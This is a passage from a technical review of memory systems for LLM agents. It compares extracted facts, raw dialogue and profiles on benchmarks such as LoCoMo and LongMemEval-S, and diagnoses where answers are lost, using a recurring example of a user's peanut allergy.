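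The most useful evidence comes from another of An's tests, which had no reranker, put session dates on every item in both stores and used the same embedding model as Yuan and colleagues. Chunks scored 47.1% and extracted records 42.5%, a gap of only 4.6 points. The records scored 14.5 points higher than in the main pipeline, even though the reader was the weaker GPT-4o-mini. An suggests that the reranker widens the gap, but in an earlier test, removing it from the main pipeline lowered the records' score from 28.6% to 20.9%, so the cause is unclear. The 15.9-point loss is best read as specific to one system. With a simple search and this amount of text, a loss of around 5 points seems more typical.

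### Evidence that facts are easier to find

*Rethinking How to Remember* tested the two halves of the argument for extraction separately before introducing TriMem, which stores facts together with the dialogue behind them. For each LoCoMo question, the researchers behind *Rethinking How to Remember* retrieved either five extracted facts or five chunks of five turns. They counted a success if the results covered at least one of the turns that LoCoMo marks as evidence:

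Hit@5 = questions with at least one evidence turn covered / all questions

Extracted facts succeeded more often than the original text. A search for "career" in the raw dialogue returned many sentences that only mentioned a job, while an extracted fact combined the relevant remarks.

The second test counted how many of the important words in the reference answers appeared anywhere in the raw dialogue, and how many appeared anywhere in the extracted facts. The facts covered 14.5% less than the dialogue. In one case, the extractor had dropped the word "trans" from a description. This measure counts a paraphrase as a loss, so it may overstate how much was lost. It may also understate the loss, because a fact may contain a full date where the speaker said only "yesterday".

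The first test is also limited because finding one turn counts as a success even if the question needs three, and because a single fact can draw on several turns, which gives it more chances to match. Five-turn chunks are also a weak baseline. *ContextFact* compared passages of different lengths on LoCoMo while always giving the reader ten different turns. The reader answered 66.7% of questions correctly with pairs of turns, 64.9% with single turns and 62.0% with groups of five. On temporal questions, it scored 61.1% with single turns and only 45.5% with groups of five.

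How a developer splits the raw text can matter as much as whether they extract facts from it. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, searching individual turns scored 78.0% on LongMemEval-S with the better of two embedding models, while searching pairs of turns scored 63.8%. On BEAM, the difference was less than three points. Comparing extraction with badly split text will make extraction look better than it is.

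### Facts that stay close to the original

Extraction can produce units larger than single facts. EMem, the system in *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, rewrites each session as short descriptions of events. Each description keeps the people, time, place and purpose together and lists the turns it came from. EMem aims to cover everything in the session, with names and dates filled in. For example, it might store "Priya's brother Tomas hurt his knee on 8 May 2026 and withdrew from the marathon he was training for" instead of separate facts about the injury and the race.

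When a question arrives, EMem retrieves 30 of these descriptions by embedding, and a language model removes the irrelevant ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with two readers. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper that used the same test set-up.

| Method | LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o-mini | LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1-mini |
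|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMem | 78.0 | 84.2 | 76.0 | 83.0 |
| Full-context baseline | 72.3 | 80.6 | 55.0 | 65.6 |
| Mem0 | 61.3 | 66.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Raw chunks of 4,096 tokens | 30.2 | 32.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

EMem beat the full history on both tests, and on LoCoMo it gave the reader model an average of only 738 tokens. This is the best evidence here that a rewritten conversation can be more useful than the original. EMem's lead over raw chunks is much weaker evidence, because the chunks were 4,096 tokens each. A whole LoCoMo conversation makes only about six chunks of that size, so a search has little to choose from.

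An built an imitation of EMem's store and compared it with small chunks in the CogCanvas pipeline. The imitation scored 36.5%, against 30.2% for the typed records and 47.4% for the chunks, and giving the reader more statements from it didn't help. An concludes that even gentle rewriting lowers accuracy. However, an important difference from EMem is that the imitation broke up each message separately, producing about 2,100 statements per conversation. EMem produced about 550, some of which combined several messages. The imitation also left out the step in which a model removes irrelevant results. In EMem, that step raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 74.8% to 78.0%, and on multi-hop questions from 63.3% to 70.2%. Nobody has yet compared the complete EMem with well-chosen raw chunks filtered the same way.

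With GPT-4.1-mini, EMem answered only 46.7% of LongMemEval-S's 30 preference questions correctly, compared with 86.7% for Nemori, which first writes a narrative of each episode. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* attributes this to EMem's extractor, which is designed for events and can drop attitudes and matters of style. The extractor would record that Priya refused a dinner but might leave out how strongly she felt about it.

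### The same ten conversations

Most of this evidence comes from the same ten conversations in LoCoMo, but there are some signs that the direction of the result is more general. When An allowed for differences between conversations, the 13.1-point lead on multi-hop questions had a 95% confidence interval of 10.2 to 15.9, so one odd conversation is unlikely to explain it. LongMemEval-S, which has a separate history for each question, gave the same ordering. So did a test on 31 Chinese conversations, where chunks scored 82.2% and extracted records 35.6%, although the extractor's instructions were in English. Language models wrote most of the dialogue in all three tests, and real people may be vaguer or more repetitive.

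The models tested are also older than the current ones. A stronger extractor might lose less, but a stronger reader might also get more out of the original text. When An switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reader and Claude Haiku 4.5 as extractor, both stores improved and the gap between them grew from 15.9 to 20.7 points, though one change of models is not enough to establish a trend.

The length of the history could matter more. A LoCoMo conversation is short enough to give the model in full, which worked better than either store in An's test with Mem0. In a history of several million tokens, many more passages would resemble any given question, so compact facts might be easier to find, and that might justify losing some detail. Neither An nor Yuan and colleagues tested histories of that length.

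They also tested only direct questions about the past. When Priya asks for a table near her flat, the assistant has to recall her allergy without being asked about it. An lists this kind of unprompted recall among the untested uses.

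## Locating the step at which an answer is lost

Suppose someone asks Priya's assistant whether she can eat food from a fryer that the kitchen also uses for peanuts, and it answers that she can, as long as her own dish contains none. The extractor may have left "even traces" out of the record about peanuts. The record may be complete, but the search may have returned others instead. Or the reader may have received the right record and failed to apply the words "even traces". The answer would be the same in each case, so a developer can't tell from it alone which part to repair.

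The records and search results often look fine too. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call failures "silent by construction" in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, because extracted facts look well formed and answers read fluently. A mistake can also take months to have an effect. According to *MemTrace* (2026), an error made while building or updating a store may surface only when a later question depends on it. Its benchmark contains 160 real failures from four memory systems, each with a human label for the faulty operation, and they proved difficult to diagnose automatically.

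### How small losses add up

A system can give many wrong answers even if each step usually works. Suppose extraction stores 90% of the facts that people later ask about, the search finds 85% of those, and the reader answers correctly 93% of the time when it has everything it needs. If the failures are independent, the chance of correctly answering a question that needs *n* facts is

(0.90 × 0.85)ⁿ × 0.93

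The table shows the result for one and three facts, with each failure counted at the step where it first occurs.

| Facts needed | Correct (%) | Lost in extraction (%) | Lost in retrieval (%) | Lost by the reader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71.1 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| Three | 41.6 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 3.1 |

Accuracy falls to about 42% on questions that need three facts, because the system has to store and find all of them. Perfect search would raise accuracy to 68%, and perfect extraction to 57%.

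Real failures are unlikely to be independent. An extractor that handles a session badly may lose several facts from it at once, so all three would survive more often than the formula predicts. But the reader is probably less accurate when it must combine three facts than when it needs only one.

### EvalMem's three checks

*EvalMem* (2026) sets out a way to examine each step separately. It needs a benchmark that identifies the evidence for every question, and a memory system that lets the tester inspect its records and search results. For each question, language models make three checks:

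1. Is the necessary fact in the store?
2. Did the system's own search return it?
3. Can the reader answer correctly from perfect evidence, taken directly from the benchmark?

EvalMem counts a retrieval error only if the fact is in the store, whereas Yuan and colleagues put facts missing from the store in the same class as stored facts that retrieval didn't find.

This rule depends on the first check, because if the checker misses a stored fact, it will label a retrieval error as an extraction error. EvalMem therefore searches the store with the missing fact itself as well as the question, and repeats the search up to four times. On LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions, a simple search using only the question missed 29.8% of the evidence known to be present, and the full procedure missed 4.4%. The store in that test held the original dialogue, so the checker may miss more when a system has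 rewritten the dialogue.

EvalMem sorts errors into 11 defect codes. The table describes each code and gives its average rate across seven memory systems on LoCoMo.

| Step | Defect | Example | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Missing | No record of Priya's allergy | 3.8 |
| Encoding | Ambiguous | "He hurt his knee" | 1.8 |
| Encoding | Wrong | Tomas hurt his knee in February | 1.3 |
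| Encoding | Invented | Priya is training for a marathon | 0.8 |
| Retrieval | Not found | The search leaves out the allergy record | 12.0 |
| Retrieval | Ranked too low | The allergy record comes sixth or lower | 3.8 |
| Retrieval | Buried | Less than a fifth of the retrieved text is relevant | 4.4 |
| Retrieval | Misleading | A question about Priya's race brings up Tomas's | 2.0 |
| Generation | Evidence ignored | The reader relies on general knowledge instead | About 2.5 |
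| Generation | Faulty reasoning | The reader miscounts the days since the injury | 2.6 |
| Generation | Failure to decline | The reader invents a race for Priya | 1.4 |

Encoding here means writing to the store, and generation means answering. EvalMem assigns codes only to wrong answers but divides by the total number of questions. One answer can have several codes.

### What the checks found

*EvalMem* tests seven systems, including MemOS and MemoryOS, using GPT-4o-mini to build the memories and answer the questions. It tests them on LoCoMo, LongMemEval-S and a new benchmark, DynaMem-Bench, which has 962 questions about ten invented people whose circumstances change.

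In LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, every system processes the same transcripts. In DynaMem-Bench, a model plays the user and holds a separate conversation with each system, so a system's replies affect what the user says next. A fixed schedule ensures that every system still receives the same facts. The test questions go through a separate channel and leave the memory store unchanged.

| Test | Retrieval defects (%) | Encoding defects (%) | Generation defects (%) | Correct answers (%) |
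|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 22.1 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 68.1 |
| LongMemEval-S | 18.3 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 73.4 |
| DynaMem-Bench | 25.9 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 60.8 |

Retrieval defects were the most common kind for every system on all three tests. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1, a better model, reduced them by only 9% on LoCoMo, compared with 19% for encoding defects and 29% for generation defects.

However, the 22.1% includes 8.2 percentage points where the search did return the fact, but too far down the list or among too much other text. Whether these count as search errors or reader errors depends on how the two are defined.

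The 12.0% for facts that the search didn't find is also uncertain. It amounts to about 15% of the answerable questions, but a separate test of retrieval limits gives 5.0% at the same limit, and *EvalMem* doesn't explain the difference. Even in that test, retrieval defects affected 13.9% of answerable questions, compared with roughly 9% for missing or faulty records. Retrieval was probably the larger problem for these systems, but the gap may be smaller than the main figures suggest.

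A wrong answer key can distort the diagnosis too. In *EvalMem*'s worked example, a LoCoMo question asks what Melanie's hand-painted bowl is a reminder of. The MemBox system had stored the relevant remark, but its search returned records about paintings and colours, and it answered that the meaning was not specified. When the reader received the remark directly, it gave the expected answer, "art and self-expression", so EvalMem diagnosed a retrieval failure. But Caroline made the remark, and she was describing "my hand-painted bowl". The question names the wrong owner, so MemBox's answer was arguably better than the reference.

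On DynaMem-Bench, the systems answered 63.0% of questions about a changing fact correctly before the change and 51.5% afterwards. Accuracy was lowest, at 47.3%, when a person's situation returned to its original state, as it would if Priya moved back to Porto. The store would then hold an old Porto record, a newer Ghent record and a current Porto record, and a system that treats Porto as outdated would get her address wrong.

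### Making stored facts easier to find

If the facts are in the store, a better index should recover some of the lost answers. *EvalMem* tests this with MemWiki, an index that a model builds from a system's records without seeing the test questions or the original evidence. The index contains short facts, tags, questions that a record could answer, and summaries of related records. For Priya's allergy, it might include the question "Is a shared fryer safe for Priya?" Every entry links to its source record, so a search that finds the entry also retrieves the record.

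MemWiki raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 70.6% on LoCoMo and from 73.4% to 75.7% on LongMemEval-S. Retrieval defects fell by 3.2 points on both. On LoCoMo, the gain ranged from 0.3 points for TiMem, whose profiles already served a similar purpose, to 4.6 points for GAM.

MemWiki extracts no new information from the dialogue, so these gains are good evidence that the stores already contained some of the missing answers. However, MemWiki also adds a reranking step, which may explain part of the improvement. Retrieval defects still affected about 19% of LoCoMo questions. MemWiki's entries can displace the original records, so *EvalMem* limits them to 30% of the results. Without this limit, accuracy fell to 64.1%, which is lower than without MemWiki.

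### Testing extraction and updating directly

EvalMem counts a lost fact only when a question depends on it. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a system's records with a list of what it should have stored. Yang and colleagues tested ProMem on this benchmark.

Models wrote life stories for 20 invented users and turned them into conversations averaging about 160,000 tokens per user. The resulting benchmark has 14,948 reference memories, including 3,122 updates, and 3,467 questions. Chen and colleagues test each system immediately after the relevant session, before later conversations can affect the result. They also have the assistant mention 2,648 false details that the user never confirms, to see whether the system stores them. Human annotators checked more than half of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the sampled items correct.

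The table gives the results as percentages. GPT-4o answered the questions and judged all three tasks.

| System | Reference facts found | Records accurate | False details ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.07 | 59.55 | 44.94 | 62.11 | 37.48 | 67.23 |
| Mem0 | 42.91 | 60.86 | 56.80 | 25.50 | 74.02 | 53.02 |
| Supermemory | 41.53 | 60.83 | 51.77 | 16.37 | 82.47 | 54.07 |
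| Memobase | 14.55 | 32.29 | 80.78 | 5.20 | 94.25 | 35.33 |
| Zep | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 47.28 | 52.31 | 55.47 |

Zep has no extraction scores because its interface couldn't list all the records from one session.

Most systems missed more than half of the updates. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to extraction, since a system can't revise a fact that it never stored. Incorrect updates were rare, at 1.15% or less, but this is weak evidence of how accurately the systems revise facts, because so few updates reached the revision stage.

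MemOS found the most facts and gave the most correct answers. It also stored 71,793 records, nearly five for every reference memory, and accepted more than half of the false details. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, which is a reason for some caution about its lead. The higher figures that Yang and colleagues gave for MemOS match two measures in *HaluMem* that are more generous. One gives important facts more weight, and the other leaves out records that don't correspond to a reference memory.

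A second version of the test adds unrelated conversation until each history reaches about 1 million tokens. On this version, Mem0 extracted only 3.23% of the reference facts but still answered 28.11% of the questions correctly, so answer accuracy alone may not be enough to detect an almost complete failure of extraction. This can happen because 24% of the questions ask about something the user never mentioned, and a system with an almost empty store can get those right by declining to answer. Another 22% contain a false premise, and all the systems did relatively well on both types.

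HaluMem doesn't test retrieval separately, so when a system had stored a fact but answered wrongly, the results don't show whether the search or the reader failed.

### Giving the reader the whole store

*ContextFact* removes the retrieval step by giving the reader model every record in the store. It tests seven memory systems this way and compares the results with giving the reader the original dialogue. The table covers LoCoMo's single-hop questions, with Qwen3.5-27B as the reader. The model answered 92.15% of these questions correctly from the dialogue.

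| System | Correct with its own search (%) | Correct with the whole store (%) | Whole store's gap to the dialogue (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.99 | 69.80 | 22.35 |
| SimpleMem | 76.69 | 79.67 | 12.48 |
| EMem | 82.40 | 84.90 | 7.25 |
| LightMem | 81.81 | 85.61 | 6.54 |
| AtomMem | 82.16 | 85.97 | 6.18 |
| Nemori | 87.75 | 87.51 | 4.64 |
| Memora | 90.37 | 90.84 | 1.31 |

Even with the search removed, answers from all seven stores scored lower than answers from the dialogue. For every system, this remaining gap was larger than the improvement from removing the search. This suggests that answers were lost mainly when the systems wrote their records, whereas EvalMem points to retrieval.

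With GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, Memora's store scored slightly higher than the dialogue (90.49% to 89.77%), but the other six still scored lower. With Qwen as the reader, six of the seven stores beat the dialogue on temporal questions. Extraction had already worked out many of the dates, which apparently made up for some of the lost detail.

A low score with the whole store can mean that information is missing, or that the reader has the right facts but fails to connect them. *ContextFact* acknowledges that the test can't separate these causes. The cause is clearer for LongMemEval-S questions about what the assistant had said. Qwen scored 98.21% on these with the full dialogue, but only 14.29% with either Mem0's whole store or Mem0's own search. Mem0 had probably not stored most of those answers, so better retrieval could not have recovered them.

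To test how much irrelevant text harms the reader, *ContextFact* also gave it only the sessions that held the evidence. This raised accuracy on multi-hop, multi-session and temporal questions by 4.61 to 17.44 points over the full dialogue. The shorter input contained no new information, so the whole gain came from leaving out the other sessions.

### Why the two diagnoses differ

*EvalMem* and the whole-store test in *ContextFact* cover different memory systems. The seven in *EvalMem* may store more of what people ask about than those in *ContextFact*, or search for it less well. Even within *ContextFact*, the score gap between answering from the whole store and answering from the dialogue ranged from about 1 to 22 points, so there is no reason to expect all systems to lose answers at the same step.

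The tests also treat a poorly written record differently. Suppose an extractor splits Priya's remark into "Priya has a peanut allergy" and "Priya reacts even to traces". EvalMem's checker compares the complete fact with the store, and its instructions allow several records to support a fact together, so it could mark the fact as present. If the search then returned only the first record, EvalMem would report a retrieval failure, although the extractor caused the problem by splitting the remark. A checker given the answer can also match it to a vague summary that would be little use to a reader.

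*ContextFact*'s test, by contrast, can understate retrieval errors. Giving the reader the whole store restores every fact that the search missed but also adds hundreds of irrelevant ones, and the two effects can cancel out. Mem0's accuracy on temporal questions fell from 58.57% with its own search to 49.84% with the whole store. A perfect search would supply the missing facts without the irrelevant ones, so it would probably help more than the table suggests.

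A fairer test would give the same reader the original evidence, then the records made from it, then the system's search results. AMA-Bench, a benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks, includes such a test, and Yu and colleagues reproduce its results. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Original evidence | Records made from it | Full system with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
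| Mem1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| A-Mem | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| MemoryBank | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

HippoRAG2 lost more in retrieval than in writing the records, while the other three systems lost more in writing them. MemoryBank lost almost nothing after that step. The test used agent tasks rather than conversations about a person's life, but it shows that the weakest step can differ between systems even when the evidence and the reader are the same.

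The step that causes the most errors can also differ between tests of one system. Yu and colleagues had three people trace the errors of LazyMem, which shortens messages at read time, to the first step that failed. On LongMemEval, 13 of 15 errors came from the shortening and none from retrieval. On LoCoMo, 24 of 60 errors came from retrieval, 24 from the reader and 12 from the shortening. Developers therefore have to run these checks on their own system and questions, because a diagnosis from another benchmark may lead them to fix the wrong step.

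### Why the agent doesn't notice what is missing

Such checks require the original evidence, which the tester has but an agent that keeps only extracted facts does not. If the agent's record is "Priya has a peanut allergy", nothing in it suggests that she said more. The record appears to answer any question about her allergy, so when asked about a shared fryer, the reader has no reason to decline to answer or to ask Priya.

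Losing the whole record could be safer than losing the detail. An agent that finds nothing about allergies might ask before it books a restaurant. *HaluMem* gives some support for this. It counts wrong or invented answers separately from questions that a system left unanswered for lack of a memory. When the longer history reduced the share of facts Mem0 found from 42.91% to 3.23%, its unanswered questions rose from 27.81% to 54.60%, while its wrong answers fell slightly, from 19.17% to 17.29%. This protection disappears if nobody asks a direct question, since an agent booking a table may never search for allergies.

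A false record is easier to detect than an omission. If the store contains "Priya is allergic to walnuts", a check against the March conversation should find no support for it, and Priya may correct it when the assistant warns her about a walnut cake. Until then, it can do harm, because the agent may act on it and a model may copy it into her profile. If the store instead omits what Priya said about traces, she sees no error to correct. She has already told the assistant about them, so she has no reason to mention them again until it recommends the wrong restaurant.

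## Keeping the original text, the facts and the profiles together

The assistant now has three kinds of material about Priya: her own words, the facts a model extracted from them, and a profile that adds judgements. Which kind it needs depends on the question.

| Question | What the answer needs | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Can Priya eat chips from a fryer that the kitchen also uses for peanuts? | Her words "even traces" | Original dialogue |
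| Did she say in July that she was moving? | Exactly what she said about the lease | Original dialogue |
| When did Tomas hurt his knee? | The date behind "last Friday" | One fact |
| Where does she live now? | Her current home | One fact |
| Would she enjoy an evening of street food? | A judgement based on the allergy and the refused dinner | Profile |

A profile might describe Priya as careful about allergens without mentioning that even traces can harm her. The dialogue contains everything she said, but the system has to find her remarks from March and July among months of chat, and the reader has to connect them. Several systems therefore keep two or three linked layers, so they can search the short records and answer from the long ones.

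### What each layer can reveal

*Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (2026) extends the data processing inequality, which Petrov and colleagues apply to extracted records, to a chain of layers, each made from the one below. For the three layers here, it becomes

*I*(*A*; *P*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *F*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *H*)

- *H* is the complete dialogue.
- *F* is the set of facts made from *H*.
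- *P* is the profile made from *F*.
- *A* is the answer to a future question.
- *I* is how much one thing reveals about another, measured in bits.

Suppose half of all people with a peanut allergy react to traces, and everyone who does says so. The dialogue then provides one bit of information about whether traces are safe, because the two answers are equally likely. If the extractor always writes only "has a peanut allergy", the facts contain no information about traces, so *I*(*A*; *F*) is zero. A profile made from those facts can't contain any either.

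The chain holds only if the system builds each layer solely from the one below, without knowing the question. In a system like ContextFact, which goes back to the dialogue when it writes its final entities, the entities can include details that the facts lack, though the dialogue still limits what they can contain.

Rewriting can still help because the inequality compares complete layers and assumes a perfect reader. A real reader receives only a selection. Suppose a question depends on four remarks, each in a separate 150-token exchange, and the reader can take 300 tokens. Only two exchanges fit, but four 20-token facts fit easily. A fact can also save the reader work, for example by giving a date instead of "last Friday".

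*MemCoRe* (2026) adapts the theory to this situation by using *I*(*M*, *Q*; *T*), which measures how well the memory *M* and the question *Q* together identify the target evidence *T*. By this standard, a shorter memory can be as good as a longer one if it drops repetition and keeps the evidence easy to find. Nobody can calculate the quantity for ordinary text, so it serves as a guide to design.

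### Following links from a fact

TriMem, the system in *Rethinking How to Remember*, keeps all three layers and uses the facts as an index to the other two:

1. A model extracts facts from windows of 40 messages. Each fact lists the turns it came from and the people it mentions.
2. A model groups the facts by person and updates a profile of each one, with sections such as personality, interests, relationships and the words that other people use about them.
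3. When a question arrives, a model works out what information it needs and writes a few search queries. The system searches the facts and keeps up to 25.
4. The system follows the links from those facts to the original turns and the profiles, and gives the reader all three.

For the question about the fryer, the search might find the fact "Priya has a peanut allergy". That fact links to her message of 3 March, where the reader can see "even traces", so the extractor's omission of those words does no harm here.

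But TriMem searches only the facts, so a shortened fact is much less damaging than a missing one. If the extractor had skipped the refused dinner, Priya's account of it would still be in the store, but no link would lead to it.

The table gives F1 scores on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini. The two middle columns show what happened when the researchers removed a layer.

| Question type | TriMem | TriMem without the dialogue | TriMem without the profiles | SimpleMem |
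|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 55.4 | 50.3 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Multi-hop | 42.6 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| Temporal | 64.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| Open-domain | 43.9 | 39.5 | 34.3 | 24.5 |
| All | 54.3 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 50.3 |

The pattern mostly fits the Priya questions, where different sources answered different questions. Single-hop questions, which ask for one detail, depended on the dialogue and hardly at all on the profiles. Open-domain questions, which often ask what a person is like or would prefer, benefited most from the profiles. For all four models tested, removing the dialogue lowered the overall score more (by 4.7 to 13.3 points) than removing the profiles did (by 2.8 to 4.7 points).

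The profiles explain only about half of TriMem's 19.4-point lead over SimpleMem on open-domain questions. Without them, TriMem was still 9.8 points ahead. Some of the rest may come from the instructions for answering, which forbid "Not mentioned", demand the shortest possible answer and give examples such as "Likely yes". Short answers score well on F1. Several of the examples also look like LoCoMo questions with the names removed, and if they are, the model saw some of the expected answers in advance. There are only 96 open-domain questions, and with Qwen3-8B, removing the profiles raised the score slightly, from 37.6 to 38.2.

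The extra layers roughly doubled the text given to the reader, from 587 tokens per question with SimpleMem to 1,217 with TriMem. That is still a small fraction of a LoCoMo conversation.

On LongMemEval, TriMem scored 82.8% and SimpleMem 76.9%, but TriMem's average weights every question equally, while SimpleMem's weights every question type equally. Averaged TriMem's way, SimpleMem would score about 75.8%, so the published figures understate TriMem's lead. TriMem did especially well on questions about what the assistant had said, scoring 91.1% compared with 75.0% for SimpleMem and 21.4% for LightMem, as one would expect of a system that can go back to the dialogue. It did worse than both SimpleMem and LightMem on temporal questions. The judge's instructions were lenient, allowing it to accept one reason out of three, or "Late October" for 25 October.

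### A full-context baseline that scores too low

In *Rethinking How to Remember*, the full-conversation baseline with GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 score of only 17.9 on LoCoMo, lower than simple passage retrieval and every memory system it was compared with. The paper describes this baseline as an upper bound on accuracy because the full conversation contains all the information.

Other researchers got very different results from the same model and benchmark. *Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 56.5 for the full conversation, and *ContextFact* reports 57.3. Their judges marked 82.5% and 84.0% of the answers correct.

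A model that understood the conversation so poorly in one test would be unlikely to do so well in the others. Answer length is a more likely cause. Suppose the reference is "8 May 2026" and the model replies, "Priya told her assistant that her brother Tomas hurt his knee on 8 May 2026." The reply contains all three reference words, but they are only three of its 15 words, so F1 is 0.33. The date alone would score 1. If TriMem had instructions to be brief and the baseline didn't, F1 would show a large gap between equally correct answers.

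TriMem's score of 54.3 is slightly below the scores for using the full conversation in the other two papers. This doesn't prove that TriMem is worse, because the instructions and scoring may differ, but the claim that it is better relies on an implausible baseline. The comparisons between versions of TriMem are more trustworthy because they don't depend on that baseline.

LongMemEval has a similar problem. The full history scores 39.6% with GPT-4.1-mini in the TriMem comparison and 65.6% in the one by Xia and colleagues.

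### Searching the dialogue as well as the facts

A system can avoid depending on its extractor by searching the original text directly. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) added this search to three existing systems. Each system searched its own memories as usual, a second search covered the original conversation, and a reranker sorted the combined results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3.6-27B. PersonaMem-v2 tests whether a system picks up preferences a user has only implied.

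| System | LongMemEval-S, memories only | LongMemEval-S, with the dialogue | PersonaMem-v2, memories only | PersonaMem-v2, with the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 73.6 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 49.6 |
| MemoryOS | 73.4 | 76.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Mem-T | 75.0 | 80.0 | 42.1 | 49.0 |

Every score rose. He and colleagues also counted the questions that plain retrieval from the dialogue answered correctly but the memory system got wrong. They call this loss the memory tax, and for SimpleMem on LongMemEval-S it fell from 12.0% to 5.2%.

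Combining processed memories with the original dialogue does not always beat searching the dialogue alone. On LongMemEval-S, plain retrieval from the dialogue with two rounds of searching scored 81.4%, ahead of all 11 memory systems that He and colleagues tested. Only SimpleMem passed it after gaining access to the dialogue, by seven questions out of 500. Similarly, An found no benefit from adding extracted records to a store of verbatim chunks. On PersonaMem-v2, plain retrieval scored 48.7%, and all three combined systems did better, MemoryOS by 4.3 points. Processed memories seem to help more when a question calls for a judgement about the user, although the PersonaMem-v2 test used only a fifth of the benchmark.

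### Giving the reader facts and entity accounts

In ContextFact, a model consults the dialogue at write time to build entity profiles. The reader later receives these profiles and the extracted facts, but none of the original turns.

At read time, the system searches facts and entities by meaning and by keyword. It follows the links between them once, so a fact about Tomas's knee can lead to the marathon entity and from there to a fact about his training. A cross-encoder then reranks facts and entities separately, and the reader receives ten of each.

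The table shows the results in *ContextFact* with Qwen3.5-27B. Memora was the strongest competitor.

| Material given to the reader | LoCoMo (%) | Tokens | LongMemEval-S (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextFact, facts and entities | 86.49 | 2,907 | 91.00 | 2,854 |
| ContextFact, facts only | 85.32 | 1,153 | 87.60 | 974 |
| Memora | 84.29 | 14,156 | 89.20 | 13,588 |
| Full dialogue | 81.69 | 20,441 | 83.20 | 103,726 |

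ContextFact needed about a fifth as many tokens as Memora. This saving is more impressive than its lead in accuracy, which is 34 questions out of 1,540 on LoCoMo and nine out of 500 on LongMemEval-S. It was also faster, averaging 1.49 seconds per question with GPT-4.1-mini on LoCoMo, compared with 8.33 for Memora.

Much of the accuracy comes from the facts alone, which are larger than the atomic facts in most systems. Each record covers one main fact together with its circumstances, reasons and outcome, even if the speaker mentioned them several turns apart. For example, "Priya refused a dinner because the restaurant could not vouch for its kitchen" would stay in one record. The researchers split their records into single sentences in one test and into atomic facts in another. The complete records gave better overall accuracy at all four token limits tested, from 500 to 4,000. Because all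 three versions came from the same records, this is good evidence that splitting facts too finely lowers accuracy.

In another test, accuracy on temporal questions was 3.74 points higher when fixed rules worked out relative dates before extraction than when the extracting model did it. The model sometimes introduced wrong dates.

Entities increase the amount of text as well as organising it, so the researchers compared them with a similar amount of extra facts.

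| Material given to the reader | Tokens | Multi-hop (%) | All LoCoMo questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten facts and ten entities | 2,907 | 84.04 | 86.49 |
| Thirty facts | 3,501 | 81.21 | 85.65 |
| Ten facts, chosen with the help of entity links | 1,171 | 78.37 | 85.84 |
| Ten facts, found directly | 1,153 | 76.95 | 85.32 |

The thirty facts covered slightly more of the evidence for multi-hop questions than the facts and entities did, but led to fewer correct answers. Gathering scattered evidence in one place therefore seems to help the reader even when it doesn't supply more evidence. The difference in correct answers is only eight questions out of 282, so the comparison would be worth repeating on another benchmark.

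Entities had the opposite effect on open-domain questions. Adding them lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 51.0% with Qwen and from 64.6% to 59.4% with GPT-4.1-mini, whereas TriMem's profiles helped most on these questions. TriMem describes the speakers' personalities and values, while ContextFact leaves the speakers out and describes their projects, possessions and acquaintances. This difference may explain the results, since knowing about Tomas's marathon would not help much in predicting whether Priya would enjoy street food. The explanation is unproven, because there were only 96 questions and the measures differed.

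The researchers also added their entities and search method to three other systems and compared each result with that of the same system given more of its own records. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 8.1 points, with the largest gain for SeCom, which stores segments of conversation. The new search method may account for part of these gains.

Accuracy depended more on the reader, the model that answers questions, than on the builder, the model that creates the memory store. Across five models in each role, switching the builder changed LoCoMo accuracy by at most 1.9 points, while switching the reader changed it by at least 6.8. As the reader, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.57% with memories built by Qwen and 93.96% with its own. Both scores are close to the point where LoCoMo's wrong reference answers make further comparison unreliable. A developer could therefore save money by using a cheap model to build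 this kind of store and a strong one to answer.

### Separating what the system stores from how it finds it

Memory systems usually search the same text they store. Long records are then hard to retrieve accurately because they cover too many subjects, while short ones leave out detail. Memora, which Xia and colleagues developed at Microsoft, gives each record a short label for searching and stores the content separately.

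In an example from *Memora*, Microsoft's blog post about the system, a user reports that Dave and Sarah have moved a prototype to 1 April, a pilot to 2 May and a first product to 30 May. The record's label is "Updated Project Orion timeline agreed by Dave and Sarah", and its content keeps all the dates. The model also writes cues, such as "Project Orion pilot timeline", as other ways to reach the same record. One cue can lead to several records, so cues also connect related memories.

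When new information arrives, the system looks for records with similar labels, and a model decides whether to update one of them or create another. Priya's addresses in Porto and Ghent could share a record called "Priya's home". This keeps related facts together and reduces the number of records. According to Microsoft, Memora stores 344 records per conversation, compared with 651 for Mem0. But the model may drop a detail each time it updates a record, so it matters whether the original text is also available.

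Xia and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini. A segment is a run of messages on one topic.

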